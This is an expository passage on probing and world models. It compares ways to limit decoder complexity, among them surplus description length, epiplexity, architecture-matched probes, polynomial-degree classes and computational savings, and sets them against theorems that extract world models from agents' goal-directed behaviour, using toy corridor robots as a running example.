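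Whitney and colleagues ask the user to choose a tolerated loss *ε*, and then measure how hard it is to learn a predictor that good. Let *L*(*i*) be the average loss after training on *i* examples. They propose two measures:

- **Surplus description length:** the sum over all *i* of max(0, *L*(*i*) − *ε*).
- ***ε* sample complexity:** the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *ε*.

They tested the measures on ELMo and the part-of-speech task. Apart from the numbers of examples, these results are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

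| Examples available | Measure | Word vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus description length, *ε* = 0.1 | over 40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Examples needed, *ε* = 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Description length ranks the word vectors first with 461 examples but last with 474,838. On the smaller dataset, the new measures give only lower bounds, so the user can tell that there isn't enough data to draw a conclusion.

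But the ranking now depends on *ε*. If we tolerate a loss of 0.5 bits in the corridor, the faulty tracker qualifies at once, and the copying robot's log needs about 11 runs. If we tolerate only 0.1 bits, the log needs about 14 runs and the faulty tracker never qualifies. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting *ε* to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data or, in an application, taking it from the system's design requirements. They also acknowledge that both measures depend on the choice of probe and training procedure. They wanted to choose representations that need less labelled data. A log that is easy to learn from may well suit that purpose better than an unreliable tracker, but it doesn't follow that the log contains a better model of the corridor.

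### The price depends on the language

Alice and Bob's code lengths depend on what they agree on beforehand. Pimentel and colleagues make this objection to description length, pointing out that one can "hack" the prior to favour whichever probes one likes. The corridor shows how much difference it makes. We can describe the same decoders in four languages, including for comparison the expanding robot, which stores the product of every subset of its moves in 1,024 coordinates:

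| Robot | List the chosen coordinates | Also state how many there are | Mark every coordinate "in" or "out" | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 5 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| Masking | 8 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Copying | 14 | 18 | 17 | 1,024 |
| Expanding | 11 | 21 | 1,025 | 1,024 |

All the figures are in bits. The first three languages describe signed products, and the lookup table gives the parity for each state the robot can be in. With lookup tables, the copying robot's decoder takes as many bits as sending all the labels. If Alice marks each coordinate "in" or "out", the copying robot takes as many bits as the tracking robot. Even a detail such as stating how many coordinates there are puts the expanding robot behind the copying robot instead of ahead of it.

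A well-known theorem seems to limit this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the invariance theorem, for any two universal programming languages there is a constant *C* such that, for every *x*,

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*.

This is because we can run any program from one language in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it. The constant *C* is at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters, whatever *x* is. A few thousand bits hardly matter for a long text. But the two languages are certain to rank a pair of objects in the same order only if the lengths of the objects' shortest programs in one language differ by more than 2*C*. The tracking and copying robots' decoders differ by 9 bits, far less than the length of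 any ordinary interpreter.

Longer runs don't help. Suppose the robots have a million coordinates and set the unused ones to +1. The program "multiply everything in memory" then decodes the parity from the copying, tracking and masking robots, and it is hardly longer than it would be for 16 coordinates. The copying robot's decoder therefore never becomes long enough for its length to count against it in every language.

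### Short decoders can do a lot of work

With a million coordinates, that short program performs 999,999 multiplications. For the tracking robot they are unnecessary, since the decoder could just copy one coordinate, but for the copying robot they are the entire computation of the parity. Description length measures how long a decoder's specification is, without counting the steps the decoder takes when it runs. To tell whether the robot or the decoder computed the parity, we have to penalize the decoder's computation separately.

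Finzi and colleagues combine a charge for length with a limit on time. To predict *Y* from *X*, consider all programs *P* that run within *T* steps, and choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + average of −log₂ *P*(*Y* | *X*),

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of *Y* given *X*, and the remaining term the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

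Their definition is meant for choosing training data, but we can apply it to decoders by letting *X* be the 1,024 states and *Y* the parities. Suppose a program can only compute a signed product of chosen coordinates or guess, and we count time in multiplications. If the limit is nine or more, the copying robot has an epiplexity of 14 bits and a time-bounded entropy of zero. If the limit is eight, no permitted product helps, so the best program guesses, and the entropy is 1,024 bits. The tracking robot has an epiplexity of 5 bits and an entropy of zero under any limit. A limit of eight therefore separates the two robots by 1,024 bits of entropy, far more than the 9-bit difference in length.

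An experiment in the same paper shows that programs may need to be longer when they have less time. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state, many steps ahead, of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to a simple local rule. One kind of model wrote out the intermediate states, and the other predicted the final state directly. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased, apparently because it was learning more of the automaton's recurring patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that this model had learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. A definition that penalises only length will therefore favour short, slow decoders, while one that limits only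 time allows long decoders full of memorised patterns.

Finding a decoder takes computation too. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner encrypts its position with a 128-bit key. A decoder with the key built in can be short and fast, but nobody could find it by training a probe on the encrypted positions. Finzi and colleagues similarly criticise usable information because the family *V* may limit a decoder's running time but not the time needed to find it. When they estimate epiplexity with neural networks, their time limit covers both training and running. The simpler of their two estimates is the area under the training curve and above the final loss, which is close to Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length with *ε* set to that loss. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude, and it is typically several times larger than their more rigorous one.

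Epiplexity therefore accounts explicitly for computation as well as description length. Its definition fixes a programming language, but the user must still choose *T*. For the copying robot, the choice between eight and nine multiplications determines whether the parity looks perfectly predictable or completely random.

### From prices to a definition

All of these measures can rank representations, but we need the extractability definition to determine whether a system contains a world model, and a ranking isn't enough for that. We could set a threshold, such as accepting only decoders that take at most 10 bits to describe. This would admit the tracking and masking robots and exclude the copying robot, as long as Alice lists coordinates without stating how many there are. If she does state the number, the masking robot's decoder takes 12 bits and the robot is excluded too. A threshold in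 bits is still a cap on complexity, and it also depends on the choice of description language.

Alternatively, containment can come in degrees, measured by the complexity of the decoder. We would then say that the tracking robot holds the parity with a decoder of 5 bits and no multiplications, and the copying robot with one of 14 bits and nine multiplications. This tells an engineer who wants to monitor the robot more than a yes or no would. But a measure with two parts doesn't always rank the robots. The masking robot's decoder takes 8 bits and one multiplication, while the expanding robot's takes 11 bits and none. To say which robot holds the parity more fully, we would have to decide how many bits to count for each multiplication.

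A graded definition would also change the conjecture that capable policies contain world models. It might become the claim that the better a policy performs, the simpler the decoder needed to recover the environment from the policy's state. One could test this claim, but "simple" needs a point of comparison. Decoding parity from the copying robot's state takes fourteen bits and nine multiplications, but so does computing it from the raw record of the robot's moves, without looking inside the robot.

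## Is there a principled place to set the bound?

To call a decoder simple, we need something to compare it with. Li and colleagues ask only that the researcher name a class of simple functions beforehand, which gives other researchers no reason to accept that class. Four arguments might justify a particular choice. They are based on the parts of the network that read the representation, the arbitrariness of the representation's coordinates, the amount of computation needed to get the variable from the input, and the purpose of asking whether the policy contains a world model.

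### What the next component can read

A network can act on a variable only if some part of it can extract that variable. Two years after arguing for the strongest possible probe, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) used this fact to propose a much tighter limit in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much a component could extract from a representation should have the same form as that component. This justifies using a linear decoder on the input to a classifier's last layer, because that layer is linear. Elsewhere, the right decoder class depends on which component reads the representation.

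They applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that handle more than one word at a time. If *r*ᵢ is the representation of word *i*, a head computes a score for each pair of words and turns the scores into weights:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*K* *r*ᵢ) · (*Q* *r*ⱼ)

*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / sum over all words *k* of exp(score(*i*, *k*)).

*K* and *Q* are matrices of learned numbers, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe is a new head of the same size with its own *K* and *Q*. Pimentel and colleagues trained it to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. The decoder class contains every distribution over trees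 that some choice of *K* and *Q* can produce.

They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree on average. From the best layer of each model, the probe extracted 28.0 bits for BERT, 27.7 for ALBERT and 25.5 for RoBERTa, or between 82% and 90% of the total. The total is an estimate from a deep neural network, so the percentages are only as accurate as that estimate. Results for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish followed the same pattern, but the probe extracted much less information from an untrained network. When the probe had to use the same matrix for *K* and *Q*, as earlier probes for syntax in effect did, it extracted at most 23 bits in English. Those earlier probes were weaker than the component that reads the representation, so they underestimated what that component could extract.

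These figures are upper limits on what the heads use. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own heads into the formula, no head's output closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads might produce one together, but whether BERT uses the trees is still unknown.

Neuroscientists have a similar argument in which the decoder is a neuron. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) treat the signal from the eye to the brain as a point in a space of about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries the signal. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point traces out a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces don't meet, so the signal contains the information needed to tell the faces apart. But the surfaces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, and no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox argue that the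 visual system gradually untangles them until a linear classifier can distinguish the faces. They use linear classifiers because a single neuron could plausibly act as one, by adding up weighted inputs and firing above a threshold. In inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, such classifiers can read an object's category from the neurons' activity within 300 milliseconds after the image appears.

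DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge that we could also describe recognition as one very complicated decision applied to the signal from the eye. They call the difference "largely terminology" and prefer to separate the representation from a simple decoder because this fits the structure of the visual system. Their argument therefore depends on the system having recognisable stages.

It also needs an accurate picture of the reader. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) doubt that linear decoders provide one. Linear decoders can be too weak, because real neurons probably combine their inputs nonlinearly. They can also be too powerful. Some use recordings from the whole brain, although no brain region reads from all of it and real neurons probably draw on few inputs. Linear decoders can also exploit patterns that no neuron could use. In scans of the primary visual cortex,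 for example, coarse biases across the tissue reveal the orientation of what a person sees, separately from the activity of the cells that compute orientation. In an artificial network, we at least know exactly what the next component is.

In the corridor, the reader is the output stage that lights the lamp. Suppose the copying robot's output stage is a single device that multiplies ten numbers. A decoder of the same form can recover the parity from the log, so the robot counts as containing the parity. If an engineer replaces the device with a chain of nine smaller ones that each multiply two numbers, a decoder modelled on one of these can't recover the parity. The robot then no longer counts as containing it, although its memory and lamp work as before. The tracking robot passes in any case. The masking robot passes if the next component can multiply two numbers and fails if it can only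 take weighted sums. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as one component, which in a transformer could be an attention head, a layer or a block of layers.

A more serious problem is that the later components together can compute far more than the next component alone. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores its position in encrypted form and has the key in its weights. At every step it decrypts the position, updates it and encrypts it again, and several later layers then decrypt it to steer. If the encryption is too complicated for a single layer to undo, the stored state does not contain the position according to the next-component rule, even though the robot keeps its position up to date and steers by it. If we replaced the encrypted position with that of another spot, the robot would steer as if it were there. The masking robot is a small version of this, because it stores both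 a key, *s*, and the parity encrypted with that key, *s* · *p*.

We could instead let the decoder compute anything that all the remaining layers can compute together. The encrypted position would then count, but so would the parity in the copying robot, because its output stage computes the parity. The two cases differ in what happened before the representation, since the vacuum cleaner had worked out its position and then encrypted it, while the copying robot had not yet worked out the parity. A rule based only on what happens after the representation can't capture this difference.

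### Decoders that don't depend on coordinates

The way we write down a network's activations is partly arbitrary. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections would not change the network's outputs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) look for decoder classes whose results do not depend on such choices.

They start with two networks that give the same output scores for every input. Let *h*(*x*) and *h*\*(*x*) be their final lists of *d* activations, and let Λ and Λ\* be the matrices that turn these lists into scores. Then, for every input *x*,

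Λ\* *h*\*(*x*) = Λ *h*(*x*).

Lee and Kondor assume that the activations *h*(*x*) span all *d* dimensions and that neither matrix ignores any direction. Some matrix *L* then undoes Λ\*, and applying it to both sides gives

*h*\*(*x*) = *L* Λ *h*(*x*).

Under these assumptions *L*Λ is invertible, so the second network's activations are the first network's activations in different coordinates. If the scores also include constants, the activations may differ by a fixed shift too, so the general relation is an affine map, *h*\*(*x*) = *B* *h*(*x*) + *b*, where *B* is an invertible matrix and *b* is a fixed vector.

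Lee and Kondor conclude that a decoder class should be closed under affine maps. If a decoder in the class reads a variable from the activations, another decoder in the class must read it equally well after any invertible affine map of the activations. Linear decoders meet this condition, but decoders that read a single coordinate don't, because a rotation can spread a variable stored in one coordinate over many. The condition therefore excludes one of the classes Li and colleagues suggest, which they used for the neuron that tracks sentiment. But the class of all continuous functions also meets the condition, so the condition alone can't set the bound.

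They therefore add that the class must be a finite-dimensional linear space, which is their way of keeping the decoder shallow. Such a class consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the class that contains only the zero function, the classes that meet both conditions are exactly the sets of all polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some whole number ℓ. The degree is the largest number of activations multiplied together in any term. Linear decoders have degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs.

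Decoding the parity takes degree 1 for the tracking robot, degree 2 for the masking robot and degree 10 for the copying robot. At degree 10 the class contains every function of the ten moves, so a limit that admits the copying robot's parity also admits all 2¹⁰²⁴ of its yes-or-no variables. That is a good reason to set the limit below 10, but the theorem provides no basis for choosing among 1, 2 and 9, and the choice between 1 and 2 determines whether the masking robot counts as containing the parity.

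To test the theory, Lee and Kondor hid two random signs in a 64-coordinate representation and tried to decode whether the signs were equal. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic probes 100%. They also confirmed that the choice of coordinates can matter. After a random affine change of coordinates, they could convert a full quadratic decoder to the new coordinates with almost no error, but a decoder restricted to 50 chosen terms in the original coordinates failed completely.

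A full quadratic decoder on 4,096 activations has over 8 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor prefer a smaller kind. A rank-1 quadratic decoder multiplies two weighted sums (each with a constant) and adds a linear function:

*f*(*u*) = (*a* · *u* + *b*)(*c* · *u* + *d*) + a linear function of *u*.

They tried it on grammatical agreement in three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes on individual words, applied them to a subject and a verb, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second decoder, which had to tell whether the two words agreed. These are the probabilities that the decoder ranks a matching pair above a mismatched one:

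| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 decoder beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. This gain makes sense because, if we write singular and plural as +1 and −1, two words agree in number when their product is +1. The full quadratic decoder did worse than the rank-1 decoder because it overfitted.

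But in every pair, the subject and the verb came from different sentences, to avoid clues about which sentence a word belonged to. The model had never processed the two words together, so it can't have worked out whether they agreed, and the decoder must have done so instead. Even a degree-2 decoder can therefore compute a variable that the network has not computed.

Degree is also a poor measure of the decoder's work. Suppose an onion memory, like those in small recurrent networks, stores ten moves in one number:

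*h* = 512*x*₁ + 256*x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀.

A decoder can find the last move with nine subtractions, by removing the first nine moves from *h* one at a time. A polynomial in *h* whose sign gives the last move, however, must have degree at least 1,023. *h* has 1,024 possible values, and the last move changes sign from each value to the next, so the polynomial must cross zero 1,023 times.

Requiring a linear space excludes some classes that do not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, probes with one hidden layer of 100 neurons are closed under affine maps, because the first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. But they do not form a linear space, because the sum of two such probes may need 200 neurons. Rank-1 quadratic decoders do not form one either, since the sum of two may have rank 2. Lee and Kondor justify these decoders as a subset of the quadratic decoders that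 keeps its form when the coordinates change. One could defend a neural probe of limited width in much the same way.

The theorem about equivalent networks also covers only the last layer. Many earlier layers set negative activations to zero, one neuron at a time. Rotating the activations just before this step and rotating them back afterwards would usually change what the network computes, so the coordinates there are not arbitrary in the same way. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which might permit richer classes of decoder. At the last layer, where their symmetry holds, the network itself applies a linear map to the activations, so the architectural principle would set the bound at degree 1, although the argument from coordinates does not rule out any degree.

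### How much work the representation saves

Another approach compares how much computation it takes to get a variable from the representation with how much it takes to get it from the input. This comparison comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Scott Aaronson used it to answer arguments like Putnam's and Searle's. Suppose somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess because we could label its possible starting states with chess positions and its final states with good moves. To use the waterfall in a game, we would have to translate the board position into a state of the waterfall, and translate the final state back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program able to do this could play equally well without the waterfall, using about the same time and memory.

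Complexity theorists face the same issue when they show that one problem, A, is at least as hard as another, B. They do this by translating instances of B into instances of A. If the translation procedure is powerful enough to solve B by itself, the translation shows nothing about how hard A is. They therefore limit the procedure to less computing power than they believe B requires.

For a world model, the decoder is the translator. Let *C*(*T* | *X*) be the smallest number of steps in which any method can compute the variable *T* from the input, and let *C*(*T* | *R*) be the smallest number from the representation. Then

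saving = *C*(*T* | *X*) − *C*(*T* | *R*).

Li and colleagues' requirement that a world model be "learned" involves a similar comparison, but between classes of functions instead of costs.

If a step is one multiplication, computing the parity from the ten moves takes nine steps. It also takes nine from the copying robot's log, so the log saves none. The tracking robot's state saves all nine, and the masking robot's saves eight. The criterion also rules out the copying robot's cell number, even though a linear decoder recovers it perfectly, because counting the moves to the right takes as much work from the log as from the input. A memory card full of camera images saves no steps either, whatever is being computed.

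The expanding robot saves nine multiplications in computing the parity. But for most of the other variables that depend on its moves, a linear decoder would have to add up hundreds of coordinates, which probably takes at least as much computation as starting from the moves. So under this criterion, unlike under a linear cap, the robot doesn't count as having a useful representation of everything.

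In a run of *n* moves, computing the parity takes *n* − 1 multiplications from the log, none from the tracking robot's state and one from the masking robot's. Different computers may count steps differently, but on any ordinary computer the number for the log grows with *n* and the other two stay small. The decoder's description length, by contrast, hardly grew with *n*.

We can prove that computing the parity of ten moves takes at least nine multiplications, because all ten moves affect the answer and each multiplication combines two numbers into one. For most variables, nobody can prove a minimum. For example, nobody knows the fewest operations needed to compute a robot's position from its camera images. Complexity theorists have not even proved that P differs from NP, or in other words that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check.

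In practice, researchers would have to compare the fastest methods they have found. Suppose they can decode the position from a network's activations in 1,000 steps, and the best known method takes a million steps from the image. The apparent saving is 999,000 steps. If somebody then finds a method that takes 2,000 steps from the image, the saving is at most 1,999 steps, even if the position could be decoded from the activations in one step. The network hasn't changed. Finding a fast method from the input can refute the claim of a large saving, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

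Encryption produces a different odd result. Suppose a corridor robot encrypts its parity, and someone with the key needs 5,000 steps to decrypt it. After ten moves, the encrypted state saves no steps, because multiplying the moves takes fewer steps than decrypting. After a million moves, it saves about 995,000 steps. The robot would therefore count as containing the parity only on long runs, even though it stores the parity in the same way throughout.

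We would also have to decide how large a saving is enough. A robot that stores the product of its first five moves, and each of the last five separately, saves four of the nine multiplications, but the criterion gives no natural threshold for how much is enough.

For some variables, saving computation seems to be the wrong requirement. Suppose a robot sees a chair, turns away and remembers where the chair is. If the chair's position was easy to read from the camera image, storing it saves almost no computation. But the robot can no longer see the chair, and remembering things that are out of sight is an obvious use for a world model. The comparison assumes that the whole history of inputs is still available, as it is to a researcher with a recording, but the robot has only its own state.

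Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, use a related measure to study when training produces a world model. They say that a network learns one if its representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a simple transformation, such as a linear one. Like Li and colleagues, they leave open which transformations count as simple. Many sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone can't identify the right set. Zhang and colleagues therefore also assume that networks favour low-complexity solutions.

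In their theory, every variable is a list of signs, each +1 or −1. A function's complexity is its degree when we write it as a weighted sum of products of those signs. The complexity of a computation with several stages is the sum of their degrees. The *conditional degree* of a task is the amount by which a representation lowers the degree of what remains to be computed. In the corridor, the parity has degree 10 as a function of the moves. As a function of the active coordinates, it has degree 10 for the copying robot, 2 for the masking robot and 1 for the tracking robot. The reductions are 0, 8 and 9, the same as the numbers of multiplications saved.

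A reduction like this doesn't always make the representation worth building, because computing the representation adds to the total degree. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task, computing a representation first never gives a lower total degree than the best direct solution. With several tasks, the network can compute the representation once and reuse it. If there are *d* hidden variables and the conditional degrees of the tasks add up to more than *d*², the shared representation has a lower total degree than separate solutions. With ten hidden signs the sum must exceed 100, so twelve tasks with a reduction of 9 each would be enough. A robot that only has to light a lamp may therefore have no reason to compute the parity as a separate quantity, but it may have one if it needs the parity for many different decisions.

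Here low complexity is a hypothesis about training. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that many kinds of network favour low-degree functions on inputs of this sort, although they find that the recovery of hidden variables depends on the architecture. If the hypothesis is right for a particular network, researchers have good reason to search it with simple decoders. They still couldn't conclude that a variable is absent just because the network stores it in a complicated form.

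### A different bound for each purpose

There may be no single correct bound, because people look for world models for different reasons. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that a study's goal should determine how powerful its probe may be. If the goal is only to predict a variable from the activations, there is no reason to limit the probe. If the goal is to find out whether later parts of the network could use the variable, the probe should imitate those parts. Most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe may be a poor imitation. If the goal is to describe how the network arranges its information, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, and a simpler form makes a more interesting finding.

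A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". The same decoder would be acceptable to someone who only wanted to identify the objects.

Ivanova and colleagues give an example from brain research, predicting whether a patient's mild cognitive impairment will develop into Alzheimer's disease within a year. Any decoder that works on new patients will do for this. But a researcher who wants to know whether an early or a late layer of an artificial network better matches a brain area needs a limit, because a powerful decoder could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and erase the difference. In such cases, Ivanova and colleagues recommend measuring the decoder's complexity instead of only asking whether it is linear.

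Suppose we give the corridor robots to people with different goals. An engineer wants an alarm to sound whenever a robot is in an odd cell. Nine multipliers attached to the copying robot's log would do this perfectly, so all three robots suit this purpose. A scientist wants to know whether a robot computes the parity before its output stage, and so needs a decoder too weak to compute the parity from the moves. A decoder that multiplies at most two numbers could recover the parity only from the tracking and masking robots.

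A third person wants to force the lamp on by editing the robot's state. For the tracking robot, they only have to write +1 into one coordinate. For the masking robot, they copy the first coordinate into the second, which makes the product +1. For the copying robot, they have to multiply nine of the moves and write the result in place of the tenth. Editing the masking robot therefore takes no multiplications, the same as editing the tracking robot, even though reading the masking robot's parity takes one.

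If containment depends on purpose, "the robot contains the parity" is incomplete until someone names the decoder class. The claim needn't be a matter of opinion, because for any given class, either some decoder in it recovers the parity or none does. The engineer and the scientist can therefore agree on the answer for each other's decoder class.

However, a purpose often fits more than one class of decoders. The scientist could have allowed products of three numbers, or of nine, and still excluded the copying robot. A researcher who finds nothing with a weak decoder could also switch to a purpose that permits a stronger decoder. Stating the purpose in advance would prevent this, but the researcher would still have to choose among the classes that fit it.

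The conjecture that capable policies contain world models is also a different claim for each decoder class. It is close to trivial for any policy that keeps its observations if decoders are unrestricted, and probably false for most large networks if decoders can read only a single coordinate. Wentworth wanted a world model that answers queries from the policy's search process, and that purpose suggests giving the decoder the same abilities that the search process has when it reads the model. Researchers would first have to find the search process, and the policy might not have one.

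| Basis for the bound | Tracking robot | Masking robot | Copying robot | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next component | Contains the parity | Contains it if the component can multiply two numbers | Contains it only if the component can multiply ten | What counts as one component |
| Independence from coordinates | Needs degree 1 | Needs degree 2 | Needs degree 10 | The highest degree allowed, and whether the class must be a linear space |
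| Saving compared with the input | Saves 9 of 9 multiplications | Saves 8 of 9 | Saves none | What counts as a step, and how large a saving is enough |
| Purpose | Suits the engineer, the scientist and the editor | Suits all three | Suits the engineer, and the editor with more work | The purpose, and often the class as well |

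## Does extracting the model from behaviour avoid the problem?

The limits so far all apply to a decoder that reads a policy's activations. We could instead ignore the activations, give the policy various goals, and work out from its choices how its environment behaves. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how the environment responds to actions, not a record of its current state.

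### How a choice reveals a probability

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Let *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ at the next step. These transition probabilities never change. The agent is deterministic, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

A basic goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. We can string basic goals together into a sequence and join sequences with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less,

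chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × best achievable chance.

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over a raised doorsill with probability *p* = 0.7 each time it tries. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start by driving forward and then get over the sill at most *k* times in ten attempts, or it can start by turning and then get over more than *k* times. The robot can't influence whether an attempt succeeds, so it can only improve its chances by picking the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

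For *k* = 6, the chance of at most six crossings is 35%, so the robot should start by turning. For *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it should start by driving forward. The best choice switches at 7, so we estimate *p* as 7/10. A robot with *δ* = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the worse choice is always much less than 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. With *δ* = 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

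Richens and colleagues prove that, in general,

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because each attempt adds two basic goals and the first action adds one. With *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as the depth grows. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If *p* = 0.01, it is about 0.015, so the agent's choices may not distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred attempts from one that never happens.

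An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. To reach the kitchen in one step as often as possible, the robot only has to pick the action most likely to lead there, without estimating how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove this with environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whether the chance of reaching the kitchen is 0.1 or 0.9, so the choice provides no information about the chance.

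### Agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent first gathered experience by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. Every agent then failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. These are the average errors in the extracted probabilities:

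| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure therefore works even for agents that do well only on average. Increasing the depth beyond about 100 made almost no difference, presumably because the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

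However, these agents had explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The procedure had no access to the estimates, so recovering them was a fair test of the procedure. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a world model acquires one.

### Random choices, hidden states and shorter goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose some of their actions at random. The failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a fair coin to choose its first action, pursue that alternative as well as possible, and still achieve at least half of the best success rate, so its first action would provide no information about the environment. For failure rates below one half, the error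 shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents, with the bound in the 50-attempt example rising from 0.075 to about 0.12.

The same bound holds when the agent can't see the state directly, even if every state looks identical, because the goals in the proof require no skill at navigation. A robot that moves at random will eventually drive at the doorsill as often as the goal requires, so it only has to get its first action right. The goals also refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and notes that it could fail if slow agents were penalised, or if goals referred only to what the agent observes. An agent to which every state looks the same could hardly have learned the probabilities from its own observations, so in that case the result depends almost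 entirely on the assumption that the agent is competent.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently. They assume that the environment can be reset, which lets a researcher recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly. They conclude that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Instead of recreating a history exactly, the researcher can accept histories that leave the agent in nearly the right belief state, which adds a small error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Nayebi's theorems about what an agent's memory must distinguish also cover random policies.

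Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between getting over the doorsill several times in a row and failing several times in a row. With *p* = 0.7, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.34, of one failure 0.30, and of four successes in a row 0.24. An optimal robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. From these two choices alone, we can infer that *p* lies between about 0.68 and 0.73.

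For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error from such goals shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n*, faster than the 1/√*n* in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. For a perfect agent, their original goals give a slightly smaller error, of order 1/*n*. Their simplified procedure already used runs of successes and failures.

### The assumption of competence

The main published criticism concerns the requirement that an agent do well at every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. So we can't assume that an imperfect policy of this kind keeps its failure rate fixed as we increase the depth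 to improve the estimates.

This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a depth and lets the agent remember its history. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof uses only a small set of goals, so failure at other goals doesn't affect it. But someone still has to establish that the agent is competent at the goals in the proof.

If the agent performs badly, the extracted model can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot gets over the doorsill 70% of the time but wrongly picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 9. We would conclude that it always gets over. Its behaviour would be sensible in a flat with an easier sill, and from the behaviour alone we can't tell a good robot in that flat from a bad robot in this one. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly enough at a whole set of goals, we can construct a false environment in which the same policy does well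 at them. The guaranteed error can be small. For example, if the depth is 100 and the agent always falls more than 50% short of a perfect success rate, but at most 10% short in the false model, then at least one probability in that model must be wrong by more than about 0.002.

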